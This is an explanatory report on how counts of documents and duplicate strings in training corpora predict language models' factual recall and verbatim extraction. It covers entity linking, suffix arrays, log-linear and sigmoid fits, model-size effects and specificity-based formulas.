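# How training-data counts predict factual recall and verbatim extraction in language models

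## What do these laws count, and what do they predict?

Frequency laws of memory statistically relate a language model's output to how often the relevant text appeared in its training data. A model is more likely to answer a factual question correctly when many training documents mention the people, places or things involved, and more likely to reproduce a passage word for word when the data contain many copies of it. Researchers found both regularities by counting these documents and copies and comparing the counts with what the model wrote.

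A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and 50 tokens are roughly 25 English words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and models in this literature have from about a hundred million to several hundred billion. The pretraining corpus is the text on which developers train the model, most of it from the web. One much-studied corpus, the Pile, holds 825 gigabytes from 22 sources. A prompt is the text that someone gives the trained model to continue. Under greedy decoding, the software appends the most probable next token to the prompt, then reruns the model on the longer text until the output is long enough.

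### Answering a question and continuing a passage

In closed-book question answering, the model answers a question without a document to consult. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) put four solved examples in the prompt, added a test question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", and had the model write one line by greedy decoding. They counted an answer as correct if it matched an entry on a list of accepted answers, regardless of how the training documents worded the fact.

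The other kind of test requires an exact match. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if some *k*-token string *p* immediately precedes *s* in the training data and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. In the paper's experiments, *s* is always 50 tokens long, and the model must reproduce every token. The extractable share rises with model size, prompt length and the number of times the string appears in the training data.

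A match does not prove that the model stored the passage, since some text is easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a model of similar size trained on the corpus containing the passages completed 40%.

Terminology varies between papers. In *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), Xiong, Zhao and colleagues call memorisation "discoverable" when the tester prompts with the true preceding text, and reserve "extractable" for strings that someone can obtain without access to the training data. This report uses "extractable" in Carlini and colleagues' sense.

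### One fact, six counts

Suppose that a corpus contains eight short documents, all invented, and that the question is where the botanist Tova Lindqvar was born.

1. "Tova Lindqvar, botanist, was born in Harnsted in 1871."
2. The same sentence, copied exactly.
3. "Tova Lindqvar, botanist, was born in Harnsted in 1872."
4. "Tova Lindqvar lectured in Harnsted last night."
5. "Tova Lindqvar married in Harnsted in 1899."
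6. "Harnsted is the birthplace of the botanist who named the ice sedge."
7. "Tova Lindqvar has published a book on mosses."
8. "The ferry to Harnsted leaves at noon."

| What is counted | Documents | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the place by name | 1–6, 8 | 7 |
| Mentions of the person by name | 1–5, 7 | 6 |
| Co-occurrences of both names | 1–5 | 5 |
| Statements of the birthplace | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 |
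| Sentence 1 with its near-duplicates | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Exact copies of sentence 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |

The ideal count for predicting an answer is the number of documents that state the fact, which here is four. No program can reliably count those in a corpus of billions of documents, so researchers use the co-occurrence count, which here wrongly counts the lecture and the wedding and misses the sentence about the sedge. The natural count for predicting whether the model will recite sentence 1 is the number of exact copies, which is two, or three if near-copies help. This count also depends on which string is chosen, since "was born in Harnsted in" occurs three times but the full sentence occurs only twice.

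### How researchers count entities

An entity is a particular person, place, organisation or other thing, as distinct from its name. Entity linking software assigns each name in a text to an entry in a database, so that "Florence" and "City of Florence" get the same identifier. Kandpal and colleagues ran such software over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores, and recorded which documents mention which entities. For each question, they then counted what they call relevant documents, which mention both the question's main entity and its answer, such as Dante and Florence.

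To check the method, they took 300 questions and read one randomly chosen document counted as relevant to each. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% held some pertinent information, and the remaining 40% or so were useless. The useless documents matter little for finding a law if their share is about the same for rare and common facts, because they then inflate every count by about the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope.

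Counting a single entity takes less computation but predicts accuracy less well. A city's name may appear in the training data a million times without ever appearing beside the name of an obscure poet. The number of documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer, correlates with accuracy overall, but Kandpal and colleagues found that the correlation disappeared among questions whose two entities co-occur fewer than five times.

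Mentions of an entity are hard to count because names are ambiguous and texts often use other terms for the same entity. "Buffalo" may be a city, an animal or a football team, and a text about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems on English Wikipedia by combining editors' hyperlinks, an entity linker, and coreference resolution, which works out what pronouns and phrases like "the team" refer to. The paper compared the resulting index with plain text search on 1,000 entities, using another language model to judge whether each retrieved passage concerned the entity. As more passages were retrieved, the index stayed at 97% precision or better, while search for the exact full name fell to 84%, and search that ignored capital letters and included nicknames fell to 27%. The computation required limits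 the method. Annotating 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end graphics processors, and that is less than a thousandth of the number used to train OLMo-2, a recent open model. In the paper's own one-billion-parameter model, co-occurrence tracked accuracy better than mentions of either entity alone or Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for fame.

Counts also depend on the unit of text. Training software cuts long documents into sequences of fixed length, so two names at opposite ends of a document may never appear in the same sequence. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared co-occurrences in the actual training sequences of the open OLMo models with co-occurrences in whole documents. The sequence counts were lower, with a fitted slope of 0.94. Document counts are therefore close enough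 for a fully trained model, but not for a partly trained one, where one has to know which documents the model has already processed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks*, computed the share of paragraphs that contain the subject of a fact, its object, or both.

### How researchers count strings

The standard tool for counting exact copies is the suffix array. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, explain it with the word "banana". Its suffixes are "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a", which begin at positions 1 to 6. Sorted alphabetically, they are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the suffix array is the list of their starting positions, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Two suffixes begin with "ana", those at positions 4 and 2, so "ana" occurs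 twice. Sorting always puts the matches next to each other, so software can find the first and last match by repeatedly halving the search range, without reading the whole corpus.

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for four open corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens, and their engine counts an n-gram of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. A precomputed table of counts would be impractical because, for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the five-token strings alone would fill 28 terabytes. Storage is still the bottleneck, since the index is 3.5 times as large as the tokenised text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a compressed relative of the suffix array to reduce the index to 44% of the size of the text, and made 46 terabytes searchable. Searches are slower, however, and some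 long queries take 25 seconds.

Near-duplicates need other methods, because one changed word breaks an exact match. Lee and colleagues first estimated the share of five-token strings that two documents have in common, then computed the edit similarity of likely pairs. To do this, they divided the number of single-token changes needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. They counted pairs above 0.8 as duplicates. Sentences 1 and 3 above differ in one word of nine, so their similarity is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. Real tests use longer passages, and the threshold for exact copies was 50 tokens. Many of the near-duplicates they found in C4, a large web corpus, were machine-made pages, such as flight advertisements that differ only in cities and dates. C4 also contained one 61-word sentence 61,036 times, although its makers had already tried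 to remove duplicates.

Near-copies of a passage also contribute to its memorisation. An experiment in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten versions of a passage in training data and measured memorisation of the original on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Ten exact copies gave 0.90. Versions with four replaced tokens gave 0.87, and versions with about a third of their tokens replaced still gave 0.68, above the 0.59 for a single copy. Counting only exact duplicates therefore understates a model's exposure to a passage.

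These counts require access to the training corpus, which most developers do not publish in full. Kandpal and colleagues could only estimate counts for OpenAI's GPT-3, by scaling up those from a smaller open corpus. Evidence from five open corpora supports this approach. The rank correlations between their relevant-document counts were between 0.87 and 0.97, so facts that are rare in one web collection tend to be rare in the others. Duplicate counts are unlikely to carry over as well, because developers remove duplicates by different rules. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of scholarly works on a topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, as a less direct proxy for the topic's frequency in training data.

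### The long tail and the shapes of the curves

A few entities appear in many documents, while most, known as the long tail, appear in very few. Under Zipf's law, the usual description of this pattern, the entity at rank *k* has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^α. If α = 1 and the most common entity appears in a million documents, the tenth appears in 100,000 and the thousandth in 1,000. Smith and colleagues measured α = 1.23 for research topics in OpenAlex. With that value in the same example, the thousandth entity would appear in about 200 documents.

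Because counts span many orders of magnitude, the laws use their logarithms. In a log-linear relation, the outcome rises by a fixed amount each time the count is multiplied by a fixed factor. If accuracy is 20% at 10 relevant documents and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase, it is 30% at 100 documents and 40% at 1,000. Ten extra documents would then raise accuracy by about 3 points for a fact that had 10, but barely change it for a fact that had 1,000.

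A log-linear law cannot hold at every count, because its predicted accuracy would eventually pass 100%. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, stays between 0% and 100%. The usual choice is the logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which equals 0.5 at *x* = 0. For example, if *x* = 2 log₁₀(*n*/1,000), where *n* is the number of documents, predicted accuracy is 2% at 10 documents, 12% at 100, 50% at 1,000, 88% at 10,000 and 98% at 100,000. Smith and colleagues call the three stretches of the curve the floor, the ramp and the ceiling. A sigmoid is nearly straight on the ramp, so researchers cannot distinguish it from a log-linear law using data from that stretch alone.

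R² measures how well a formula fits. It is one minus the sum of the squared prediction errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the outcomes from their mean. For example, suppose four equally large groups of questions have 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 relevant documents and accuracies of 20, 30, 50 and 60%. The best straight line against the logarithm of the document count predicts 19, 33, 47 and 61%. The squared errors add up to 20 and the squared distances from the mean to 1,000, so R² is 0.98. On single questions, each of which the model gets either right or wrong, the same line has an R² of about 0.10, because it predicts 47% for every question in the 50% group, while the model gets half of them right and half wrong.

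Published R² values therefore mean little unless the reader knows what each data point represents. Carlini and colleagues report an R² of 0.998 for the log-linear effect of model size on extraction, from a fit to four model sizes, each averaged over a large sample of passages. Smith and colleagues report 0.599 for the harder task of fitting 384 combinations of model and topic, each with about ten generated references.

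### Why a law without internals sets the bar

A law is behavioural if it uses only what can be observed from outside the network: counts in the corpus, the number of parameters, the prompt and the output. The number of parameters qualifies because the network's designers choose it. A behavioural law does not use the parameters' values after training or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a prompt.

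Such a law gives a baseline for research on the inside of models. If a pattern in the activations is strong for facts the model can recall and weak for facts it cannot, the pattern may reveal how the model stores facts, or it may be another consequence of how often those facts appear in the training data. Merullo and colleagues measured how well a linear map inside the model captures a relation, such as that between a country and its largest city. This measure correlated at 0.82 with how often the paired names co-occurred in training, so using it to predict recall would, to a large degree, be an indirect way of counting documents.

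The fair test of an internal measurement is to predict recall of the same facts from counts and model size, then add the measurement and see how much the prediction improves. If counts alone give an R² of 0.60, the internal measurement alone 0.55 and the two together 0.62, the internal measurement has added 0.02. Inaccurate counts weaken the baseline, so an internal measurement that only tracks the true frequency more closely will seem to add new information.

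## How does question-answering accuracy change with the number of relevant documents?

Each tenfold increase in relevant documents added about ten percentage points of accuracy for BLOOM-176B, the largest open model in 2022 whose training text was also public. Kandpal and colleagues found that it answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the question's main entity and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Later studies found the same upward trend in other models and languages, but they disagree more about whether a larger model can make up for a shortage of documents.

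### The rise in accuracy on trivia questions

Kandpal and colleagues tested the BLOOM models (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and the GPT-Neo family (125 million to 20 billion) on trivia questions from TriviaQA and on queries people had typed into Google, from Natural Questions. Because both families' training data is public, the researchers could run entity linking on the same text the models had learned from, which was part of the 2.1 terabytes they processed.

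Before counting documents, they had to decide which two entities each question is about. They ran the entity linker on the question joined to all its accepted answers, since the extra text made linking more accurate. They took the most common entity among the accepted answers as the answer entity, then chose the entity in the question that appears with it in the most documents. They dropped a question if the linker found no entity in the question or the answer, or if no document contained both entities, which they took to be a linking error. The curve therefore starts at one relevant document and doesn't show accuracy for facts that are absent from the corpus.

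This pairing rule can select the wrong entity. For example, one TriviaQA question names an architect and asks which New York building by that architect was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. The answer is the Chrysler Building. If the linker recognises "New York" as an entity, the rule will probably select it instead of the architect, because far more documents mention the Chrysler Building together with the city. The count would then include many pages that never mention the architect. Such errors help explain why precision was only about 60% in the hand check.

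Kandpal and colleagues grouped questions by powers of ten, from 1 to 10 relevant documents, from 10 to 100 and so on, and averaged the accuracy in each group. They left out groups with fewer than 500 questions. The averages show the trend but hide how much questions within a group differ. Most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so the accuracy curve is best supported in that range.

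In every model tested, accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. The increase was greater for larger models. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M. Accuracy on Natural Questions was lower overall but followed the same trend.

Collecting more text of the same kind therefore raises accuracy only slowly. A corpus five times as large would contain roughly five times as many documents about each fact, and at ten points per tenfold increase, accuracy would rise by about seven points. Kandpal and colleagues also doubted that more varied sources would help much more, because the same facts tend to be rare in all of them.

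### Are questions about rare facts simply harder?

The correlation could have causes other than the number of relevant documents. Questions about famous people and places might be easier, or question writers might phrase questions about obscure ones less clearly.

When fewer than five documents mention both the question entity and the answer entity, the number of documents that mention either entity does not predict accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues concluded that single-entity counts predict accuracy elsewhere only because common entities co-occur with others more often. This test covers only questions with fewer than five co-occurrences, so an entity's fame could still matter for facts that appear in more documents.

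Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to check whether the rare questions were badly phrased or hard to understand. Five annotators had answered each of a set of Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. The researchers compared one annotator's answer with the other four and found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They suggested that questions about rare entities tend to ask for simple facts, and that the Wikipedia pages on these entities are shorter and so easier to search.

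The annotators could read the answer, so this result doesn't measure how many people would know it from memory, but it does show that the rare questions were clear. The GPT-Neo models also did better on rare questions than on common ones when the prompt included the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the answer. This text raised their accuracy steeply, most of all on rare facts. Even three paragraphs chosen by BM25, a standard keyword-search method, raised accuracy regardless of how many relevant documents the training data contained. The models evidently understood the questions about rare facts, and failed on them because they lacked the information.

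### Retraining without the relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues tested causation directly by removing documents from the training data. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each group, removed every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. They trained each model for one pass through its data.

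Both models did poorly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, and the difference between them was small. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many. Both models answered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the loss. Something in the removed documents had been helping the first model answer.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but an overall decline would affect those questions too. A better comparison would have been a third model trained without a random 30% of C4. The log-linear trend can be used to estimate roughly how much accuracy that model would lose. A random cut would multiply every count by 0.7, and since log₁₀ 0.7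 is −0.15, accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points at BLOOM-176B's slope. Shorter training is therefore unlikely to explain a large loss on common facts.

It is harder to tell which part of the removed documents mattered. Removing every page that mentions both Dante and Florence removes the statements of his birthplace, but also most of what the corpus contains about his life. The second model may have failed because it lacked the particular fact, or because it had learned little about either entity. Almost all of the missing 30% also concerned common facts, since 100 questions with at most 10 documents each account for at most 1,000 documents.

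The experiment compares keeping all of the relevant documents with removing all of them, so it cannot confirm the slope. Confirming it would require removing nine tenths of the documents about a fact and checking whether accuracy falls by ten points. The small loss on rare questions is also ambiguous, because a model that answers few of them correctly has little accuracy to lose.

### Twelve languages and the course of training

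Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked the same relation during a model's pretraining. They used OLMo-7B because its developers released its corpus and its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They tested the model on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, each phrased as a question in 12 languages. They measured a fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain the names of both its subject and its object in the language of the question.

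After 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer across all languages. The correlation was weak at 10,000 steps but had reached 0.95 by 30,000 steps, or about 125 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues used counts from the whole corpus at every checkpoint. These counts overstate what the model had seen by the earlier checkpoints, but by a similar factor for every common fact, so the correlation changes little.

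Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and barely improved afterwards, although the model went on to process eight times as much text. At ten points per tenfold increase, it would have gained another nine points. It probably gained less because most of these facts are common in English and accuracy on them was already near its maximum. Liu and colleagues suggest that prompt wording causes some failures on frequent facts. If it also caused the remaining errors here, more exposure would not fix them.

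For each language, they also looked for the count that best separates the facts the model recalls from those it does not. The results for six of the languages show how much this threshold varies. The last column gives the number of facts the model recalled even though their count was below the threshold.

| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Facts classified correctly | Correct answers below the threshold |
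|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be about 80% accurate, only slightly below the English figure.

In Catalan, almost a third of all facts were below the threshold but still answered correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, meaning that the model learned the fact from English text and could produce it in another language. As evidence, they found that when the model answered a question about a rare fact correctly, its internal representation of the question was closer to that of the English version than when it answered incorrectly. Languages written in the Latin alphabet benefited across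 a wider range of facts, probably because many names look alike, such as "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish.

Guessing probably accounts for some of these answers too, because the surprising successes were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. A model can guess the right continent fairly often even if the fact never appears in Arabic in its training data.

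Documents in one language can contribute to answers in another, so a Korean count of zero does not mean that the fact was absent from the training data. A count for one language can also be too high. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a search for the French pair also finds English documents. Liu and colleagues analysed the effect of these shared spellings and found that their conclusions held.

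### Proxies for counts in closed corpora

When the training corpus is private, researchers need a substitute for document counts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly views of an entity's Wikipedia page. Page views are free to look up, whereas entity linking takes weeks of computation. They are also available before anyone knows the answer, because they depend only on the entity in the question, while a co-occurrence count requires both that entity and the answer.

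To test this proxy, Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They took facts of 16 types from Wikidata, a public database, and used templates to turn each fact into a question, such as who directed a given film. PopQA has many more questions about obscure subjects than Natural Questions does. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of page views for almost every type of fact. On individual questions, the correlation between the two was about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters.

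Page views were a good enough proxy to improve question answering. Mallen and colleagues built a system that uses retrieved or generated text only when page views fall below a threshold, set separately for each type of fact. With GPT-3, it reached 46.5% accuracy on PopQA, 5.3 points higher than any system that treated all questions the same way.

Popularity was least related to accuracy on questions where the model could guess the answer. Accuracy was high on questions about which country a place is in, but it had no clear relation to page views. Mallen and colleagues took this as a sign that models often use clues in the question instead of recalling the fact. Accuracy was lower on questions about directors and authors, and it was clearly related to page views. A question set with many guessable answers will therefore make a model's recall appear less dependent on frequency than it is.

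Counts from an open corpus can also substitute for counts from a closed one, since the rank correlations between corpora range from 0.87 to 0.97. Every correlation below 0.94 that Kandpal and colleagues found involved Wikipedia, whose coverage differs somewhat from the wider web's. Rank correlations compare only the order of facts, so they support the claim that one fact is rarer than another in a closed corpus, but cannot show how many documents in that corpus mention either.

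Random errors in a proxy make the measured effect of frequency smaller than the real one. If the logarithm of the proxy equals the logarithm of the true count plus an independent error, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by *V*/(*V* + *E*). Here *V* is the variance of the logarithm of the true count, and *E* is the variance of the error. If *V* is 1 and *E* is 0.5, a true gain of ten points per tenfold increase in the count will be measured as 6.7 points.

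The size of the error for page views is uncertain. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the average log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of an entity's name, with no other text in the prompt. Over 22 models, the rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so page views reflect a good part of a model's familiarity with names. The comparison is indirect because a name's probability also depends on how predictable its spelling is.

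Other errors are systematic, so more data will not average them out. Page views are counted per entity, so every fact about an entity gets the same number. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared questions whose answer is the name of a place or institution with questions about the year it was founded. For obscure entities, which have articles in at most five language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 30% of the name questions and 26% of the year questions correctly. For prominent entities, which have articles in 16 or more editions, they answered 73% and 47% correctly. Many documents mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. A count of how often the bridge and the year appear together would reflect this difference.

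Shared names cause a different error. Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists and gave full credit only for answers that included both the person's field and a specific detail, such as a paper or an employer. Among researchers with similar citation counts, models recognised 22.6% of those with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with unique names. Text about several people with the same name may make it harder for a model to learn about any of them. Shared names can also make citation counts a poor proxy. Some highly cited researchers whom the models seemed not to know had been credited with the citations of namesakes in chemistry or medicine. Citation counts and a related index together explained only about 35% of the variance in recognition.

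Page views also change over time. A film released after a model was trained can have millions of page views but no documents in the training corpus. Someone who was famous twenty years ago may appear in many documents but get few page views today. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that page views depend on time and may not match how often people write about a subject.

### Can larger models learn rare facts?

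Accuracy also rises log-linearly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues took the questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy against the logarithm of their size. A straight line fitted the results with an R² of 0.98. By extending the line, they found that a BLOOM model would need over 10^18 parameters to match the accuracy of people and of a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction instead gives 10^15 as the size needed for competitive accuracy on such questions, without explaining the thousandfold difference. Fits to other models and question sets in the appendix imply still other sizes, all of them enormous.

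The estimated model size is sensitive to small changes in the fitted line, because the BLOOM models span 2.5 powers of ten in size and the extrapolation extends almost seven further. If accuracy rises by 4 points per tenfold increase in size and the target is 27 points above BLOOM-176B, a model would need 6.75 more tenfold increases, or about 10^18 parameters. With a slope of 7.2 points, it would need 3.75, or about 10^15 parameters. The target was also demanding, because the people, unlike the models, had the relevant page in front of them.

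Mallen and colleagues were even more pessimistic about the benefits of increasing model size. On the 4,000 PopQA questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% correctly, and the strongest GPT-3 model answered 19%. Larger models improved almost entirely on questions about popular subjects. They inferred that larger models can reliably recall less popular facts than smaller models can, but that no model of practical size would reliably recall facts far into the long tail.

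Results from 2025 and 2026 show that this was too pessimistic. Only evaluations without search can test this, because models with tools score almost perfectly even on a difficult set such as *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, without search, on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Overall accuracy rose by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). Smith and colleagues found a similar log-linear rise for scholarly references within four model families.

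The average conceals large differences between the tiers:

| Tier, from best known to most obscure | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 2.2 |

These slopes are consistent with each tier following an S-shaped curve. Almost all the models can answer the easiest questions and almost none can answer the hardest, so size makes the most difference for questions of medium difficulty. A line fitted to small models on hard questions covers only the flat beginning of the curve, so it will greatly overestimate the size needed for high accuracy.

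In tier 6, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67.4%. At 7.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a gain of 51 points would require a model with more than 10^18 parameters, about the size that Kandpal and colleagues had calculated. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.5, but storing that many parameters at two bytes each would take more than two million terabytes. Li estimates from accuracy in all the tiers that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters.

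The comparison has three weaknesses. Li put a question in tier 6 if Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, got it wrong and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got it right. This selection lowers the scores of models that resemble Kimi and makes the trend among open models look flatter. GPT-5.5 may also have trained on more documents about these facts, in which case size is only part of the explanation. The tiers also do not correspond to document counts, so it is unknown how many of the questions would fall below the limit of 100 relevant documents.

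Reasoning before answering can also improve recall, without a larger model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on tier 6 rose from 16.5% to 46.4% when it generated a chain of reasoning first. The 2022 tests required an immediate answer, so they could not have revealed this. Newer training methods seem to have done little to increase how much a model of a given size can recall. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.33, which includes zero.

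In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail on rare facts because they never stored them or because they cannot retrieve them. They ranked 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by page views and compared the bottom fifth with the top fifth. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing item after reading the article up to that point. They counted it as recallable if the model also answered four questions about it, two asking for the subject and two for the object.

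Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning raised these rates by 20.1 and 11.3 points, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. In smaller models, storage was the greater problem. Google's open Gemma3 models had failed to store 85% of all the facts at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

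Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro could recall about 60% of the rare facts in their set without reasoning, whereas Mallen and colleagues had found that GPT-3 correctly answered 19% of the least popular questions in PopQA. The questions differ too much for the two figures to measure progress exactly. The rare facts in Calderon and colleagues' set also appear in Wikipedia articles, so they are not especially obscure, and the text before the missing item may help a model guess it. Still, the results show that models with far fewer than a quadrillion parameters can recall many rare facts, although they recall popular facts considerably more often.

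## Can one formula predict factual recall from frequency and model size?

Two papers from 2026 put frequency and model size into a single formula, but neither tests whether the formula predicts recall for a model left out of the fit. *Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts names in the training data and reaches an R² of up to 0.865, but it fits a separate line to each model, and its term for model size adds almost nothing. Smith and colleagues fit one curve to 16 models. In that fit, model size matters a great deal, but R² is 0.599, and their measure of frequency is a rough proxy for counts in the training data.

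### Specificity

The trend that Kandpal and colleagues found implies that two facts are equally easy to learn if the pair of names in each fact co-occurs equally often. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model also learns a fact more easily if the two names rarely appear apart, a property they call specificity. They expect a model to learn the location of Nvidia's headquarters more easily than Apple's, because the word "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts.

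Their formula, Size-dependent Mutual Information (SMI), has three steps. Let P(s) be the share of documents that contain the subject of the fact, P(o) the share that contain the object, and P(s,o) the share that contain both. The first step is

I(s,o) = P(s,o) · log₂[P(s,o) / (P(s) · P(o))]

If the two names were scattered independently, a share P(s) · P(o) of the documents would contain both by chance. The fraction therefore measures how many times more often they co-occur than chance would produce. Here are two invented facts in a corpus of a million documents:

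| | Fact A | Fact B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the subject | 200 | 10,000 |
| Documents with the object | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Documents with both | 100 | 100 |
| Documents with both, expected by chance | 0.2 | 50 |
| I(s,o) | 0.00090 | 0.00010 |

Both facts have the same co-occurrence count, but I(s,o) is nine times as large for fact A. Jiang and colleagues discard facts whose names co-occur no more often than chance, because the next step takes the logarithm of I(s,o), which is zero or negative for those facts.

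The second step takes the logarithm of I(s,o) and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The result is called MI, after mutual information, a quantity in information theory that adds up similar terms for every combination of the presence and absence of s and o. In an earlier version of the paper, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a logarithm of −30 becomes 0 and a logarithm of 0 becomes 1. On that scale, fact A has an MI of 0.66 and fact B has an MI of 0.56.

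The last step brings in the number of parameters, Φ:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

The exponent falls towards 1 as the model grows, so SMI rises towards MI. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the exponent is 1.03, and the two facts have SMI values of 0.65 and 0.55.

### How well SMI fits

Jiang and colleagues took 12,671 facts of 15 types, such as birthplaces, occupations and headquarters, from the ParaRel dataset. They had GPT-4o write 20 wordings for each type, from "[S] was born in" to "[S] first saw the light in", where [S] stands for the subject. They tested 21 public models with published training data, from 14 million to 176 billion parameters, and three models they trained themselves. Each model completed each sentence 20 times with random sampling, so the accuracy for each fact is an average over 400 completions. A completion counted as correct if it contained the expected name.

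They then grouped facts with similar values, averaged the accuracy in each group and fitted a straight line for each model. The table shows R² for some of the models with each of three predictors: the logarithm of the co-occurrence count, MI and SMI.

| Model | Co-occurrence | MI (adds specificity) | SMI (adds size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.240 | 0.375 | 0.378 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.524 | 0.701 | 0.705 |
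| Pythia-1.4B | 0.574 | 0.799 | 0.803 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.602 | 0.853 | 0.856 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.865 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.644 | 0.764 | 0.766 |
| Jiang and colleagues' 7B model | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

Specificity improved the fit for all 24 models, and it mattered most for rare facts. Among the fifth of facts with the lowest co-occurrence, R² for Pythia-12B was 0.047 with the count alone and 0.757 with SMI. The count predicts little in this group because it varies less there than in the full set, while the frequencies of the separate names still differ widely.

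The improvement is hard to measure from the table's R² values because Jiang and colleagues grouped the facts by co-occurrence for one column and by MI for the next, so the lines are fitted to different group averages. A predictor that sorts facts into groups with smoother averages can raise R² without predicting individual facts much better. The error on individual facts did fall, but by much less than the R² values imply.

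The logarithm is essential. With the raw co-occurrence count as the predictor, R² was below 0.07 for every model and 0.000 for Pythia-12B.

### Why model size adds almost nothing to SMI

Size is constant within one model, so it cannot explain why the model knows one fact and not another. Adding size to a predictor, or multiplying the predictor by it, leaves R² unchanged. Jiang and colleagues make this point themselves about two simpler formulas that combine the co-occurrence count with size.

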